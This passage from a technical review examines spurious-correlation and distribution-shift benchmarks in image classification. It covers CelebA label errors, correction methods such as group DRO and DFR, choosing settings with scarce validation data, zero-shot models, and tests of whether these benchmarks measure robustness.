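| Male | 23 | 12 | 4.2% | 0.2% |

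The paper's abstract swaps the two error rates for open mouths. The later correction of the dataset raised the share of open mouths from 48% to 63%, which confirms that the table has the rates the right way round.

Blond hair and smiling, two of the most popular labels for simulated shifts, have no audited error rate because the annotators disagreed too often. Duplicate photographs give a rough lower limit on the error rate. If two copies have contradictory values, one must be wrong, so at least 1.1% of the hair values and 1.9% of the smile values in these pairs are errors. This count misses errors that affect both copies.

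Thyagarajan, Snorrason and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data*, reviewed 100 random images and judged 15 mislabelled. They checked only a handful of attributes, including smiling and beards but not hair colour, and counted an image as mislabelled if any of these was wrong. They extrapolated to about 30,000 mislabelled images in the full dataset, but with a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 23%.

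Errors this common needn't lower the score, because a network can learn them. About 12% of the original values for open mouths are wrong, so if the errors were random, no network could be expected to match more than about 88% of the values. Networks trained on the original values matched 94%. The same networks scored only 85–86% on corrected test values, while networks trained and tested on corrected values scored 95%. The networks trained on the original values had apparently learned how the annotators judged a closed mouth, including their mistakes.

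Even a low rate of labeling errors can make many of the labels in a small group wrong. Suppose 1% of the non-blond men in CelebA's training set were wrongly labeled blond. That would be about 670 images, or 48% of the 1,387 images labeled as blond men. The same error rate among non-blond women would account for only 3% of the images labeled as blond women.

If those errors were random and the test set had them too, a classifier that always recognised the true hair colour would score only about 52% on blond men. Methods such as group DRO score close to 90%, so either the real error rate is well below 1% or the errors follow a visible pattern, such as light brown hair marked as blond.

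Mistakes in the gender annotation could have the opposite effect. Most classifiers do well on blond women, so any who were marked male would make accuracy on the "blond men" group look better than it is. According to the audit, 4.2% of the images marked male were mislabeled. If the women among them were blond as often as other women, they would make up about half of the 1,387 "blond men". This estimate is very rough because the audit found only 21 such errors.

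### Choosing settings on validation data

If the validation images have group labels, researchers can choose the settings that give the highest worst-group accuracy on those images. But the labels reveal which attribute will matter in the test and which images are counterexamples. A method that needs no group labels for training may still depend on them for choosing settings.

The validation score used to decide when to stop training can greatly affect worst-group accuracy. In 2023, Yang and colleagues compared ways to choose the stopping point when nobody has annotated the attribute. They measured how far each fell below the best worst-group test accuracy that any stopping point achieved. Averaged over six datasets, stopping at the highest overall accuracy lost 15.0 points, while stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy (the accuracy on the label the network handles worst) lost 1.8.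 On CelebA, the losses were 18.6 and 5.0 points.

Worst-class accuracy needs only the class labels. It probably works on CelebA because a network that rarely predicts "blond" does badly on blond women as well as blond men, which lowers accuracy for the whole blond class.

When the spurious correlation affects both labels equally, a classifier can have high accuracy on each label and still fail on the small groups. Suppose the four groups of label and attribute make up 49%, 1%, 1% and 49% of the validation set, and the attribute matches the label in the two large groups. A classifier that always follows the attribute is then right for 98% of the images of each label but for none of the images in the two small groups.

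### Two validation images per rare group

Delzer and Bender used exactly these proportions in an April 2026 study that tested correction methods under a severe shortage of data. They built two tasks from CelebA, each in two versions, and five versions of three other datasets.

In the smiling task, every photograph has a watermark of varying opacity added to its lower right corner. In the symmetric version, 98% of the smiling faces have a mostly opaque watermark and 98% of the non-smiling faces have a mostly transparent one. The blond-hair task uses gender as the attribute instead of a watermark. In its asymmetric version, the non-blond images show equal numbers of men and women, but 98% of the blond images show women.

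Every version has 800 training and 200 validation images, half with each label. Each rare group has 8 training and 2 validation images. The symmetric versions have two rare groups and the asymmetric ones have one. The test sets are much larger, with 4,850 images per group for smiling and 165 in the smallest group for blond hair.

The table's first three results columns are for standard training, and the last two are for counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), the correction method with the highest balanced accuracy on all four CelebA versions.

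| Task | Overall accuracy, validation | Balanced accuracy, test | Worst group, test | Balanced accuracy with CFKD | Worst group with CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, symmetric | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% | 79.6% | 51.2% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 77.5% | 59.4% | 1.0% | 86.6% | 84.4% |
| Blond, symmetric | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% | 79.1% | 52.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 89.0% | 76.2% | 40.6% | 87.2% | 67.9% |

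Validation accuracy was thus 94%, while test accuracy was close to chance. In three of the four versions, the network classified all 8 training images in each rare group correctly, presumably because it had memorised them. Gender lowered accuracy less than the watermark did, perhaps because gender is harder to recognise.

CFKD edits photographs until the classifier's prediction changes, and a teacher then checks whether the true label has changed too. If only the watermark has changed, for example, the edited image joins the training set as a counterexample. The teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. The other methods had no teacher, although most of them received group labels, which CFKD doesn't use.

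Delzer and Bender used balanced validation accuracy to choose settings for the methods that used group labels. With two images in a group, the group's accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100%, so a single image moves the balanced score by 12.5 points. Some settings are therefore likely to score well by luck. A network that is right on 40% of a rare group has a 16% chance of getting both images right. If 13 independent settings each produce a network of that quality, there is a 90% chance that at least one gets both right.

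P-ClArC, one of the methods tested, removes the attribute's signal at one layer of the network, chosen from 13 candidates. On the asymmetric blond-hair task, validation accuracy was highest at layer 1 and test accuracy at layer 6, so choosing the layer by validation accuracy gave a network with lower test accuracy than was available.

A related method, RR-ClArC, penalises the network for responding to the attribute and has more settings to tune. For the symmetric smiling task, Delzer and Bender also tried it with group labels from an automatic tool, which sorts images by the regions that influenced the network's prediction. Only 20% of the 30 images the tool assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. The 20 settings with the best validation scores varied widely in test accuracy. The chosen one reached a balanced accuracy of 57.0%, compared with 68.7% when the true group labels guided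 training and selection. Another of the 20 would have reached about 68.7%, so the loss in accuracy came mainly from selection rather than training.

Group DRO had few settings to tune and gave steadier results. Delzer and Bender suggest that having fewer candidates lowers the risk of picking one that fits the two validation images by luck.

Some of the differences between methods on the blond-hair task amount to only a few images. In the symmetric version, retraining only the last layer on a small balanced set raised balanced accuracy from 72.7% to 73.1% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 38.2% to 35.8%. If the worst group was the one with 165 images, that drop is four images. Delzer and Bender also started from a single trained network for each version, so their results don't show how much the scores would change with another training run.

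### Predicting accuracy without test labels

Other methods try to estimate a network's accuracy from unlabelled test images, for instance from how confident its answers are. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained networks. For each dataset, it compared the predicted ranking of the networks with the true one, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for opposite rankings.

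On CIFAR-10-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs, the ten methods averaged 0.75. On three datasets with strong spurious correlations, they averaged 0.06 on Waterbirds, 0.04 on CelebA and −0.25 on the CheXpert chest X-rays. No method exceeded 0.7 on CelebA, and only one did on each of the other two.

Yu and colleagues suggest that accuracy is overestimated because networks are overconfident. A standard network that has learned to associate blond hair with women may classify a blond man as "not blond" with high confidence, so a method that estimates accuracy from the network's confidence will give too high a figure.

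The choice of test sets may also explain some of the methods' poor results. For these three datasets, Yu and colleagues tested only on the group they expected to be worst, such as the 180 blond men in CelebA, so every test image has the same label. Two of the methods compare the network's predicted labels with the label proportions in the validation data, where only about 15% of people are blond. If a network correctly calls all 180 men blond, its predictions differ as much as possible from the validation data, and the methods rate it as poor. This would produce strongly negative correlations, and the two methods' correlations on CelebA were −0.92 and −0.83. The effect comes from extreme label shift and could occur without any spurious correlation.

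A control experiment partly separates the effect of having a single label from that of spurious correlation. Yu and colleagues applied five methods that don't need a variety of labels to single categories of PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each test set had only one label but no strong spurious correlation, and the average correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.79. The same five methods average only 0.28 on CelebA, 0.29 on Waterbirds and −0.50 on CheXpert. Having a single label therefore can't fully explain these five methods' poor results on those datasets, although PACS also differs from them in many other ways.

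## What comparisons of methods and models have found

Most of the training methods compared on these benchmarks try to reduce the influence of the largest groups. In CelebA's blond-hair task, for example, the training set has 71,629 images of non-blond women and only 1,387 of blond men.

### How the main correction methods work

Reweighting makes images from rare groups count more in the average loss. If the target is four equal groups, each image of a blond man gets a weight of 29 and each image of a non-blond woman a weight of 0.57. Oversampling reaches the same balance by drawing each image of a blond man about 52 times as often as each image of a non-blond woman. Undersampling discards most of the data to leave 1,387 images in every group, but Sagawa and colleagues found that it can help a large network when reweighting fails.

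Group DRO (short for distributionally robust optimisation) changes the weights during training. At each step, it measures the average loss in every group and updates that group's weight:

new weight(g) ∝ old weight(g) · exp(η · loss(g))

The small number η sets how fast the weights change. The method rescales the weights to add up to 1, then adjusts the network to lower the weighted loss. A group with a higher loss than the others therefore gains weight at every step, however few images it has.

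Logit adjustment changes the network's scores, called logits, instead of the weights. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the network predicts the group. During training, the method adds τ · log(training share) to each group's score, where τ is a setting. This term accounts for how common the group is, so the network's own scores only have to capture what the image shows. At test time, the classifier uses those scores without the term.

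Setting τ = 1 gives the Bayes correction for a test set with groups of equal size. Suppose 10% of the training photographs of men with a certain ambiguous hair colour are labelled "blond". CelebA has 48 times as many non-blond men as blond men, so the adjusted odds of "blond" are (0.1/0.9) × 48 = 5.3, a probability of 84%. As Zhu and colleagues raised τ from 0 to 2, average accuracy fell steadily, while worst-group accuracy peaked at about τ = 1.

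Deep feature reweighting (DFR) first trains the whole network in the standard way, then fits a new last layer on a dataset with equally sized groups, leaving the other layers unchanged. The idea is that the network has already learned useful features for both hair and gender, and only combines them badly. The last layer has few parameters, so a small balanced dataset can be enough.

All these methods require a record of which group each training image belongs to, at least for the images they balance. If nobody has annotated the attribute, the methods can balance only the labels or use guessed groups.

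### Two earlier benchmarks

In 2021, Wiles and colleagues compared 19 methods on six image datasets, training more than 85,000 models. Four of the datasets were simple, such as dSprites and Shapes3D. The other two were Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals, and iWildCam, a set of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The researchers simulated spurious correlations and rare and unseen attribute values, and also varied the amount of data and label noise.

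No method was best throughout. CycleGAN was the most consistent under spurious correlation. It is a network that learns to change an attribute of an image while keeping the rest, so it can create the missing counterexamples. Pretraining, which means training the network on a large general collection (here ImageNet) before the actual task, was the most consistent for rare attribute values. It also did best on the simple datasets when some attribute values were unseen, but not on Camelyon17 or iWildCam. When the researchers reduced the training data, pretraining and CycleGAN still helped, but standard image augmentations (random changes to the training images, such as cropping them or altering their colours) did poorly.

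Two years later, Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, training more than 10,000 models. Their main results are for the case where neither the training nor the validation data has attribute annotations. The table gives worst-group accuracy for some of the methods and datasets. In Living17, the test images show subtypes of each animal class that were missing from training, such as a different kind of bear.

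| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | NICO++ | Living17 | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1% | 57.6% | 41.7% | 35.0% | 27.7% | 59.9% |
| Reweighting | 71.9% | 69.6% | 73.7% | 25.0% | 27.7% | 63.6% |
| Resampling | 70.0% | 74.1% | 74.3% | 30.6% | 31.4% | 64.3% |
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 68.3% | 74.7% | 31.1% | 31.1% | 64.5% |
| DFR | 89.0% | 73.7% | 75.8% | 38.0% | 26.3% | 66.2% |

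The methods helped a lot on CelebA and CheXpert, where the labels are imbalanced, and little or not at all on NICO++ and Living17, which test unseen combinations or subtypes. Without attribute annotations, reweighting, resampling and group DRO treat each label as one group, so their gains on CelebA come from correcting for the shortage of blond people without using gender.

DFR's large lead on Waterbirds may come from the makeup of the validation set. In its original form, DFR fits the last layer on held-out validation images. The Waterbirds validation set already has half of each type of bird on each background, so balancing its labels also balances all four groups. On CelebA, where the validation images have the same skew as the training images, DFR did no better than resampling.

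Yang and colleagues balanced the data separately for the last layer and for the earlier layers to find out which part of the network needs correcting. Balancing the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlation and by 11.9 points on those dominated by label imbalance. It made no difference for rare attribute values and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points for unseen ones. Balancing the earlier layers added 1.1 points for rare attribute values and slightly lowered accuracy for the other three types of shift. These results fit the idea behind DFR, since a new last layer can recombine existing features but can't supply features that the network never learned.

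### Several shifts at once

Real data may contain several shifts at once. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, published in January 2025, tests such combinations with 26 methods and more than 100,000 trained models. On CelebA, the label is gender and the three attributes are hair colour (black or other), smiling (yes or no) and hair style (straight or other). One combination could be a training set in which hair colour predicts gender in 99% of images, few people smile, and everyone has straight hair.

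The study uses three basic shifts: a spurious correlation with 1% counterexamples, rare attribute values, and unseen attribute values. There are 33 ways to assign them to the three attributes:

- One shift on one attribute gives 3 × 3 = 9 cases.
- Two different shifts on two attributes give 3 × 6 = 18 cases.
- All three shifts on separate attributes give 6 cases.

Repeating this for CelebA, DeepFashion (photographs of clothing), dSprites, Shapes3D and SmallNORB (photographs of toys) gives 165 pairs of training and test sets, and three natural datasets bring the total to 168. In the controlled cases, the score is average accuracy on a balanced test set. For CelebA, this set has 800 images, 50 for each combination of gender and the three attributes.

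Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones, except when spurious correlation was involved. Spurious correlation alone was harder than rare and unseen values together, and adding the other shifts to it hardly reduced accuracy further, possibly in part because accuracy had little room to fall. A gender classifier that always follows hair colour scores 50% on the balanced test set, the same as guessing, so a further shift can't lower its score much.

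The following table shows the study's average accuracies. The augmentation row is the average of four recipes for changing training images at random.

| | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | Natural, from scratch | Natural, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| ResNet50 | 60.1% | 82.6% | 52.6% | 67.8% |
| Vision transformer | 49.6% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 70.9% |
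| Augmentation | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| Group DRO | 63.3% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% |

Pretraining on ImageNet made by far the largest difference, adding 19 points to ResNet18 in the controlled cases. Augmentation added 7 points without pretraining and 2 points with it. Group DRO scored about the same as standard training.

The paper concludes that a method that helps against one shift tends to help against the others. This seems to conflict with what Yang and colleagues found because different methods succeeded in the two studies. Rebalancing corrects a particular fault in the label-attribute table, while pretraining and augmentation improve the network's features more generally.

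Augmentation helped even when there was no shift. The controlled training sets have 49 to 1,600 images, so it may have helped mainly by making up for a lack of data.

The small sets also make it hard to tune a method against spurious correlation. On CelebA, the validation set has only about 34 images, with the same skewed mix of labels and attributes as the training set. If 1% of images are counterexamples, the validation set will usually contain none, and you then can't tell from the validation score whether a setting makes the network rely less on the attribute.

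### Results on natural datasets

The three natural datasets are iWildCam, Camelyon17 and fMoW, which contains satellite images labelled by type of building or land use. The test images come from new camera locations in iWildCam, other hospitals in Camelyon17, and different years and regions in fMoW.

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* states that augmentation works best on both controlled and natural data, but the evidence for natural data is weak. The paper names ResNet18 as the basis for all methods, but the augmented networks used the same amount of memory on iWildCam as ResNet50, so ResNet50 is probably the right comparison. Compared with ResNet50, augmentation lowers accuracy by 1.4 points without pretraining and raises it by 0.5 points with pretraining. A pretrained vision transformer without any of these augmentation methods scored higher than their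 average.

The study also includes zero-shot models, which classify images using a written prompt, without training on the dataset. CLIP, for example, learned to match images with text by training on captioned pictures. It compares a photograph with descriptions such as "a photo of a woman" and picks the closest.

| Zero-shot model | Controlled datasets | Natural datasets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, large version | 86.2% | 29.1% |
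| LLaVA-1.5 | 88.2% | 24.0% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o | 82.6% | 45.2% |

Zero-shot models' scores on controlled datasets are weak evidence of resistance to the simulated shifts, because these models never use the skewed training set. A zero-shot model's accuracy is therefore the same in all 33 cases for a dataset. The model avoids a correlation that exists only in that training set, but it may still have learned others from its own training data.

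The models may have scored low on the natural datasets because they hadn't learned to recognise the animal species or tumours in tissue slides, rather than because they handle shift poorly. Training LLaVA-1.5 on each dataset raised its accuracy from 5% to 91% on iWildCam, from 16% to 73% on fMoW and from 51% to 95% on Camelyon17. No conventional network in the study exceeded 71% on iWildCam or 52% on fMoW.

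Prompt wording also affected scores. On dSprites, LLaVA-1.5 scored 49% with a general prompt and 86% with one that asked specifically about the object. On CelebA gender, InstructBLIP scored 99% with one general prompt and 71% with another. The main comparison uses the best prompt for each model and dataset, which favours the zero-shot models.

CLIP dates from 2021, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 from 2023, and GPT-4o and Phi-3.5-vision from 2024. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the figures do not show what current models can do without training on a dataset.

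### Choosing a method from the dataset

Wiles and colleagues had wished for a way to pick a good method without trying them all. Jiang and Teney tested whether a small network, which they call a selector, could learn to do this. They built 720 training sets from CelebA, using four label-attribute pairs, three sizes and 60 settings of the label-attribute table for each pair and size. They then proceeded as follows:

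1. Train a classifier on every dataset with each of five methods: standard training, group DRO, oversampling, undersampling and logit adjustment.
2. Measure worst-group error on balanced test images, and call a method suitable if its error is within 5 points of the lowest.
3. Describe each dataset by its size, the three shares that define its table, and how easily a network can detect the attribute.
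4. Train the selector on 80% of the datasets to predict the suitable methods from the description.
5. For each remaining dataset, use the method that the selector rates highest.

To estimate how easy the attribute is to detect, they measured how tightly images cluster in a pretrained network's features. They divided the average distance from an image to the centre of its label's cluster by the average distance to the centre of its attribute value's cluster. A higher ratio means the attribute is easier to detect relative to the label.

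The next table gives average worst-group error, so lower is better. The MetaShift columns use the selector trained on CelebA, without further training. "ResNet18" and "CLIP" are the pretrained networks to which the researchers added a new last layer.

| Method | CelebA, ResNet18 | CelebA, CLIP | MetaShift, ResNet18 | MetaShift, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 57.8% | 49.1% | 47.1% | 35.6% |
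| Group DRO | 52.5% | 45.7% | 45.0% | 33.4% |
| Oversampling | 52.4% | 45.8% | 45.1% | 33.2% |
| Logit adjustment | 53.1% | 41.4% | 40.5% | 28.0% |
| Undersampling | 49.8% | 41.6% | 40.1% | 28.3% |
| Learned selector | 47.7% | 39.1% | 39.0% | 27.2% |
| Best method for each dataset | 44.9% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 24.5% |

On CelebA with ResNet18, always undersampling lowered the error by 8.0 points compared with standard training, and the selector lowered it by another 2.1. Undersampling was the best fixed method, but this was clear only after the methods had been tested. Choosing one method beforehand, based on results on the selector's training datasets, gave an error of 51.3%, which was 3.6 points higher than the selector's.

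The last row is probably too optimistic. The test sets are half the size of the training sets, so the smallest have only 25 images per group, and an error of 50% on 25 images has a standard error of 10 points. The lowest of five errors measured on such a set is low partly by chance, so the true gap between the selector and the best possible choice is probably smaller than the 2.8 points in the table.

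With ResNet18, the selector chose a suitable method for 75% of the CelebA datasets and 81% of the MetaShift ones, compared with 29% and 33% for random choice. It still worked when the researchers replaced the attribute annotations with guesses made by clustering the images, reaching 73% on CelebA and 83% on MetaShift. The benefit shrank when they trained and scored it on the average error over the four groups instead of the worst group's error. On CelebA, the selector's error was 35.1%, against 35.7% for a fixed method picked beforehand.

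A decision tree, whose rules people can read, did almost as well as the selector. Its rules were roughly:

- With severe shifts and enough images, undersample.
- With severe shifts and few images, use logit adjustment.
- With fairly large shifts and enough images, group DRO can also be a good choice.
- With mild shifts, use standard training or oversampling.

The first two rules make sense because undersampling can leave very little data. If a binary label and a binary attribute are each evenly split and agree in 90% of 1,000 images, the two smaller groups have 50 images each. Undersampling cuts all four groups to that size, which leaves 200 images. With the same proportions in a dataset of 200 images, it leaves 40.

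The errors in the table are high because the training sets have at most 1,000 images and the researchers trained only the last layer. In a separate test on CelebA, they trained all of ResNet18 and added simple augmentations, and the selector's error fell from 47.7% to 34.8%. This drop is as large as the difference between standard training and the best method for each dataset. A variant that predicts each method's error did slightly better, at 34.5%.

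### Why one pretrained model can score 98% or 27%

Published scores for the same pretrained model can look contradictory. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* reports a score of 97.6% for CLIP's large version, ViT-L/14, on classifying gender in CelebA. Zhu and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 27.0% for the same model on classifying blond hair. Neither study trained the model on CelebA. The two results use different tasks and metrics, and the blond-hair result also depends heavily on the prompt.

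The blond-hair figure is low largely because of the choice of score, since average accuracy on that task was 85.9%. But a classifier that always answered "not blond" would do about as well, because about 85% of the people in CelebA are not blond.

For gender, the choice between average and worst-group accuracy can make only a small difference. An accuracy of 97.6% on 800 images means 19 errors. The balanced test set has 200 images for each combination of gender and hair colour, so even if all 19 errors fell in one group, its accuracy would still be 90.5%. CLIP's worst-group accuracy is therefore at least 63 points higher for gender than for blond hair. Many features of a face indicate gender, while the boundary between blond and light brown is vague. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, two annotators who labelled the same images disagreed about blond hair far more often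 than about gender.

Zhu and colleagues also tried prompts that describe the group as well as the label, such as "a photo of a waterbird on land". The first two rows of this table show the effect for ViT-L/14. The other rows show results after they trained a new last layer on CLIP's features.

| | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
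| Zero-shot, label only | 85.9% | 27.0% | 88.2% | 26.5% |
| Zero-shot, group described | 83.1% | 66.9% | 85.8% | 25.4% |
| Standard training | 94.7% | 28.3% | 97.6% | 65.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.2% | 88.3% | 96.4% | 90.8% |
| DFR | 90.8% | 85.6% | 97.8% | 89.7% |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate | 91.0% | 90.4% | 94.6% | 87.2% |

Describing the group in the prompt raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 40 points but lowered it slightly on Waterbirds. With a smaller CLIP network, ResNet-50, it lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA too, from 55.0% to 53.4%. A prompt that helps with one task and model may therefore not help with another.

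The bottom four rows use the same image features, but worst-group accuracy on CelebA ranges from 28% to 90%. So CLIP's features must contain enough information about hair colour to classify all four groups well, but the zero-shot prompts and standard training don't make good use of it.

Project-Probe-Aggregate, Zhu and colleagues' own method, needs no group labels for training, though the researchers used them on the validation images to choose settings. It removes the parts of CLIP's features that match the label names and trains a classifier on the rest, which makes it rely more on the attribute. Images that this classifier gets wrong are probably counterexamples, so the method puts them in separate groups, then applies logit adjustment. With the ResNet-50 version on CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 91.1%, close to the 91.5% with the true groups.

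The best possible rule for average group error adds up the probabilities of all groups with the same label. The paper presents its final rule as the best possible one, but that rule adds up scores that are logarithms of probabilities, which can give a different answer. The support for the method therefore comes from its results rather than from that argument.

### Differences between pretrained models

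The choice of pretrained network also matters. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) compared six pretrained networks on a new version of Waterbirds. This version excludes backgrounds that already contained birds, so the scores are not directly comparable with those on the standard benchmark.

| Network | Pretraining | Average over groups | Worst group |
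|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | images with captions | 72.7% | 50.7% |
| DeiT | ImageNet, with labels | 87.4% | 73.3% |
| MaxViT | ImageNet, with labels | 87.5% | 77.7% |
| DINO | ImageNet, without labels | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| Swin | ImageNet, with labels | 92.7% | 83.4% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million images, without labels | 98.3% | 96.7% |

DINOv2 classified almost 97% of the images in its worst group correctly, 46 percentage points more than CLIP on the same images. The reason is not clear from this comparison, because the networks differ in design, training method and data. DINOv2 may, for instance, have trained on many more pictures of similar birds. Yang and colleagues had found that pretraining on larger and more varied datasets consistently improved worst-group accuracy. They also found that pretraining with labels usually beat pretraining without them. Here, however, DeiT, which was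 pretrained with labels, did not beat DINO, which has the same design and was trained on the same images without labels.

Balasubramanian and colleagues then looked for the parts of each network that respond most to the location in a picture but not to the bird. They replaced the output of each of the ten strongest with its average over the dataset, so it no longer varied from image to image. Worst-group accuracy rose from 50.7% to 74.4% for CLIP but only from 96.7% to 97.8% for DINOv2. This is good evidence that the background caused many of CLIP's errors, since removing information from the network made it more accurate.

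## Whether these benchmarks measure robustness

A training method that does well on one of these benchmarks may do poorly on another, which suggests that robustness is not a single ability or that some of the benchmarks do not measure it. In 2024, Bell and colleagues compared the worst-group accuracies that *Change is Hard* had reported a year earlier. Across methods, accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and those on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. DFR, which retrains the last layer on balanced data, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

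Some of this disagreement is unsurprising because the datasets contain different shifts. *NICO++* compares nine datasets, and its own has the largest change in the images themselves and the smallest change in how images relate to labels. A method that weakens the link between a bird and its background therefore has little to correct in that dataset.

Chance probably contributes too. A worst-group score on NICO++ is based on about 50 images, which gives a standard error of 6.9 points at 38% accuracy. The published scores of the different methods had a standard deviation of only 5.8 points. Testing the methods on the same images removes some of that error from the comparison, but a method's rank on NICO++ is still imprecise. The order also varies with the setting. In the earlier comparison without attribute annotations, DFR beat both standard training and group DRO on NICO++. When Bell and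 colleagues trained the methods themselves, LISA, which blends pairs of training images, replaced DFR as the best method on Waterbirds.

### Three tests for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose three conditions for a useful benchmark of spurious correlation:

- A network from standard training is much less accurate on some groups than on others. Otherwise there is nothing to correct.
- Different methods get different worst-group accuracies.
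- The ranking of methods resembles the rankings from benchmarks of similar difficulty more than those from benchmarks of different difficulty.

"Difficulty" here means difficulty caused by the spurious correlation. To measure it, they train the same network twice, once in the standard way and once with the groups reweighted to count equally. They then compare the probabilities that the two networks give to the right labels in the worst test group:

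K = log [P(labels | images, reweighted network) / P(labels | images, standard network)]

The reported values are presumably averages per image, because they are so small. If so, CelebA's K of 2.39 means that the reweighted network typically gives the right label about 11 times the probability that the standard network gives it, for example 88% instead of 8%. A K of zero means that reweighting makes no difference, so NICO++'s K of −0.47 means that reweighting made the predictions for its worst group worse.

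K behaved as intended in most checks. It rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA, and fell when they covered the Waterbirds backgrounds with noise. Using group DRO instead of reweighting gave almost the same values. But errors in the attribute annotations made the correlation harder to detect with K.

The table shows K and the results of the three tests. The two spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column shows how much the correlation between two benchmarks' results falls for each unit of difference in K, so a higher number is better. Citybirds is a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. The animal and plant photographs are the ones from Asia and Europe described earlier. CivilComments and MultiNLI contain text, and their K values come from a different type of network, so they aren't comparable with the others.

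| Benchmark | K | Spread over groups | Spread over methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| Animals and plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
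| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG, a set of images showing objects on varied backgrounds, fails all three tests, and that MultiNLI and the animals and plants fail only the last. They add that they are not criticizing MultiNLI, which its creators built for a different purpose.

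The tests are rougher than these verdicts suggest. A spread over methods of 2.2 points fails and one of 3.0 passes, with no stated cut-off. The animals and plants pass the first test even though the attribute is of almost no use to a network, so the test can't distinguish a spurious correlation from groups that are unequally hard. The two highest agreement scores belong to Waterbirds and Citybirds, which show the same kinds of birds in the same group sizes. Two near-copies should have a similar K and similar rankings whether or not either measures robustness.

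### Choosing a method by the most similar benchmark

Bell and colleagues recommend choosing a method for a new dataset by calculating the dataset's K, finding the benchmark with the closest K and using the method that did best on that benchmark. They tested this on eight datasets and compared it with always using group DRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and with always using resampling, which had the best average over the valid ones.

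The method recommended by the closest benchmark gave the best result on four of the eight datasets and tied with resampling on a fifth, NICO++. Where it was best outright, it beat the better of resampling and group DRO by 0.1 to 1.1 points of worst-group accuracy. On MetaShift, it scored 72.3% and resampling 80.0%. Averaged over the eight datasets, resampling scored highest at 72.3%, compared with 71.8% for the recommended methods and 71.5% for group DRO.

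Some of these differences amount to only a few images. The NICO++ scores of 33.3% and 35.6%, for example, correspond to 15 and 16 correct answers out of 45. The evidence for matching by K is therefore thin, though it supports leaving out benchmarks on which all methods score the same. The procedure also needs group labels for the new dataset to calculate K.

### Accuracy on the line

Even if simulated benchmarks agreed with one another, that wouldn't show that they predict anything about natural shifts. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, for instance, the advantage of augmentation on controlled datasets mostly disappeared on natural ones. One finding from research on natural shifts also seems to imply that spurious correlations are unimportant.

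In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that networks that did better on new images of the same kind as their training set nearly always did better on shifted images too. This held across network designs, training settings and amounts of training data. It held for variants of the photograph collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for the satellite images of fMoW and for the wildlife photographs of iWildCam. The relationship was weaker for the tissue slides of Camelyon17 and for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10.

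The line appears after a transformation that stretches out accuracies near 0 and 100%:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy to a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If a = 1 and b = −0.5, for example, a network with 90% accuracy on familiar data has 78% on shifted data, and one with 95% has 87%. The shift lowers the accuracy of both networks but doesn't change which one is more accurate.

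A harmful spurious correlation should produce the opposite pattern. Relying on it raises a network's accuracy on familiar data and lowers it on shifted data, so the networks with the best familiar scores should do badly after the shift. Because researchers rarely saw this, many took the line as a sign that such correlations are uncommon in practice. An earlier paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), also suggested this. It compared standard training with specialised methods on seven datasets, together named DomainBed, and found that carefully implemented standard training was as good as the best specialised method.

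The positive correlation between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) performance has exceptions. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found that the two were inversely correlated in several natural datasets, as reported in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*.

### When a shift exposes a spurious correlation

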